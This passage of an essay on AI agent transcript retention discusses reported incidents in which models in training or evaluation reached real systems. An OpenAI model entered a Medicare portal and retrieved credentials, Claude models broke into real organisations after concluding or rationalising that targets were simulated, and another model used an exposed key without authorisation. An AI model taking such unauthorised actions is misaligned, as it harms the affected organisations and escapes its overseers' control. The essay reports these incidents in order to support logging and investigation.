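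| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began to search the records of earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare access among them. No alarm led to the discovery, and Services Australia had not noticed the access. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that without the company's email the breach "might not have been discovered".

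A log kept for 30 days would have been deleted 24 days before OpenAI documented the access. OpenAI still had the evidence because the model was working for OpenAI, so the deletion terms for customers did not apply. If a customer's agent had done the same thing through the API and the customer had kept no transcripts, the only remaining record might have been the portal's own logs, which nobody was checking for intruders.

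OpenAI's description of the incident also changed. On 10 September it said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. But *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which OpenAI published on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. This matters because an organisation needs to replace exposed credentials quickly. Services Australia was right to check its own logs to see whether the model had done more than OpenAI reported.

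### Six runs among 141,006

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face two days earlier, Anthropic started to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days.

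Anthropic's Claude model broke into the systems of three real organisations. In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to break into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of text. The environment belonged to an outside company, Irregular, and did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the break-in. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

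The three incidents involved only six runs. If Anthropic had kept a random 1% of its transcripts, it would have had about a 6% chance of keeping at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and about a four-in-a-million chance of keeping at least one from each incident.

The transcripts also contained information missing from the affected organisations' own logs. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because its computer's clock showed the year 2026. An internal research model stopped once it concluded its target was real. The reasoning text may be incomplete, but without it, all three incidents would look like ordinary break-ins.

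The organisations that most need to know what an agent did may depend on a developer they have no contract with. Anthropic says it was discussing with METR an independent review that would include all the transcripts. It planned to publish one transcript with light redactions and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. That is a fair reason to withhold transcripts from the public, but not from the organisation each one concerns.

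### Searching can cost more than storing

Anthropic found its incidents in a day because it knew what to look for and had fairly few runs to search. OpenAI's review is much larger. It covers about 50 petabytes of data and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), goes back to November 2025. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI expected the review to take months.

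At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing 50 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month. According to Information Age, OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, or about $15 million a month. A company that keeps everything but cannot afford to search it may have evidence of an incident for years without knowing it. Indexing each run by the tools it used and the outside addresses it contacted would make the search cheaper, because investigators could start with the runs that reached off-limits systems.

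### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs, while the new laws in California and New York mainly require reports.

| Rule | What companies must record or report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, to help people identify risks and monitor the system | Over the system's lifetime |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
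| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them | In general 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents, with the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
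| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must report safety incidents | 72 hours |

The AI Act uses "provider" for a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A shop that builds its own agent on somebody else's model could therefore be both provider and deployer.

Most of these duties are not yet in force in the EU. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 is in a separate chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, so it should have little effect before those dates. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's will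 apply from 1 January 2027.

Even when the AI Act's duties apply, they may not produce a record detailed enough to reconstruct a run. Article 12 describes the purposes of a log but mostly leaves its contents open. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a company could argue that a trace with tool names, times and error codes is enough, although such a trace of the refund would not contain "4500".

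ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on logging in AI systems, could specify the details. It became a draft international standard in 2025 and describes common logging capabilities and a shared way to organise the information. Whether it helps investigators will depend on whether it requires companies to store the text of inputs and tool results or lets them decide based on their own risk assessments.

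The AI Act's logging duties would not have covered the two cases above anyway, because the agents were in training or evaluation and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The refund agent would probably be exempt too, because customer refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but it doesn't specify what to log.

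One rule in Article 73 would help investigators. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. This would discourage providers from repairing the harness before trying to explain the incident.

The Medicare access would probably not have been reportable in California either. The state's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and a model's reading of files on a statistics server is unlikely to meet it. If a 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the access by 27 August, two weeks before it did. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August.

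These time limits start only when a company learns of an incident, so a company that keeps no transcripts, or never searches them, may never have to report anything. A duty to report works much better when combined with a duty to keep and review records. Reports can also prompt other companies to search their own records, as OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to do.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. For now, OpenAI publishes cases of unintended model behaviour under a voluntary framework. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes the first six, which OpenAI published in September. In one, a model looking for earnings figures in a Californian county used an exposed key without authorisation. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, more than three months before it published the case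 and 25 days before another of its models entered the Medicare portal.

### The case for deleting records

Transcripts include messages from people who have done nothing wrong, such as a customer who mentions an illness or a divorce when writing to the shop about a refund. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only for a specified purpose, and only as much and for as long as that purpose requires. Investigating errors and fraud can be such a purpose, but a company probably can't justify keeping every transcript indefinitely just because one might someday be useful. Data protection law can also override the AI Act's six-month minimum.

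Stored transcripts are also a security risk, because anyone who steals the archive gets every password, piece of source code and customer list in it. The deployer and the provider also have trade secrets to protect. The deployer's prompts may describe how its business works, and a competitor could use the provider's raw reasoning text to train a rival model.

A court may also require records to be kept for an unrelated lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. On 13 May 2025, a judge in that case ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output in conversations that users had deleted. The order applied to ChatGPT's consumer versions and to ordinary API customers. If a shop had relied on the 30-day limit, OpenAI would have kept its customers' messages for longer, even though neither the shop nor its customers were involved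 in the lawsuit.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already saved. In January 2026 a second judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not affect API customers with zero retention, since OpenAI had stored nothing of theirs. This is a strong argument for zero retention, but a deployer with such terms has to keep its own transcripts if it wants to investigate an incident.

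### Tiered retention

A company can keep different parts of the record for different periods. The shop might keep full transcripts for six months, then delete the conversations but keep the arguments and results of every tool call that moved money. A 30-day limit would have lost the evidence in both the Medicare case and the earliest of Anthropic's, while a 120-day limit would have preserved it. Two cases are too few to set a general rule, especially as both came to light only because of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI evidently considers older runs worth searching, since its review goes back to November 2025.

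Tiers work badly when the cause of an incident lies in an older run that seemed harmless. If the refund agent first uses a wrong note seven months after writing it, the shop will have deleted the conversation that explains the note. When a run changes the agent's memory, the shop could avoid this problem by keeping that run's transcript for as long as the note exists.

### Encryption and controlled access

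Encryption lets a company keep the text while restricting who can read it. The shop could encrypt each transcript with a separate key and require both its privacy officer and an outside auditor to approve access. If it deletes a key, nobody can read that transcript, even in old backups.

Requiring separate approval to read each transcript would prevent the kind of search that uncovered the Medicare and Anthropic incidents, because nobody suspected those runs and so nobody would have asked to open them. Software would have to scan all the transcripts and pass only suspicious ones to a person. This is less intrusive than letting employees read them all, but the software still needs access to every transcript and may miss incidents.

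OpenAI is previewing a version of this with customers, called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to make zero retention compatible with safety monitoring, according to Willing (2026) in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* reports that the system looks for patterns across related interactions and returns only limited safety signals to OpenAI. The content either stays on infrastructure the customer controls or remains encrypted with the customer's keys.

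Such a system could alert OpenAI to suspicious behavior by an agent, but an investigator would still have to get the text from the customer. That is reasonable if the customer is a bank whose own agent has made a mistake. It offers much less protection if the customer is using the agent to attack somebody else, because the suspect then controls the evidence.

### Preservation triggered by an alert

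A company can also delete most transcripts quickly but keep everything connected with an alert. This requires good monitoring, and OpenAI's seems to have improved. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the live internet in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. That would leave plenty of time to preserve the records, even if transcripts were normally deleted after one day. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another, more recent incident within 48 hours.

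However, this approach preserves only the records that monitoring flags. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the Medicare access, but it makes this claim in hindsight, as it does the one about Hugging Face, and the access set off no effective alarm in June. Anthropic had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs that would have exposed its incidents in April. A company that deleted unflagged transcripts after a day would have had nothing to search in July.

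The shop could therefore keep all its transcripts for six months and use alerts only to extend that period. Other events should extend it too, such as a customer's complaint, a discrepancy on the bank statement or news of a similar incident at another company. The shop should also ask the provider, the supplier and the payment company straight away to keep their records, because each may delete them on its own schedule.
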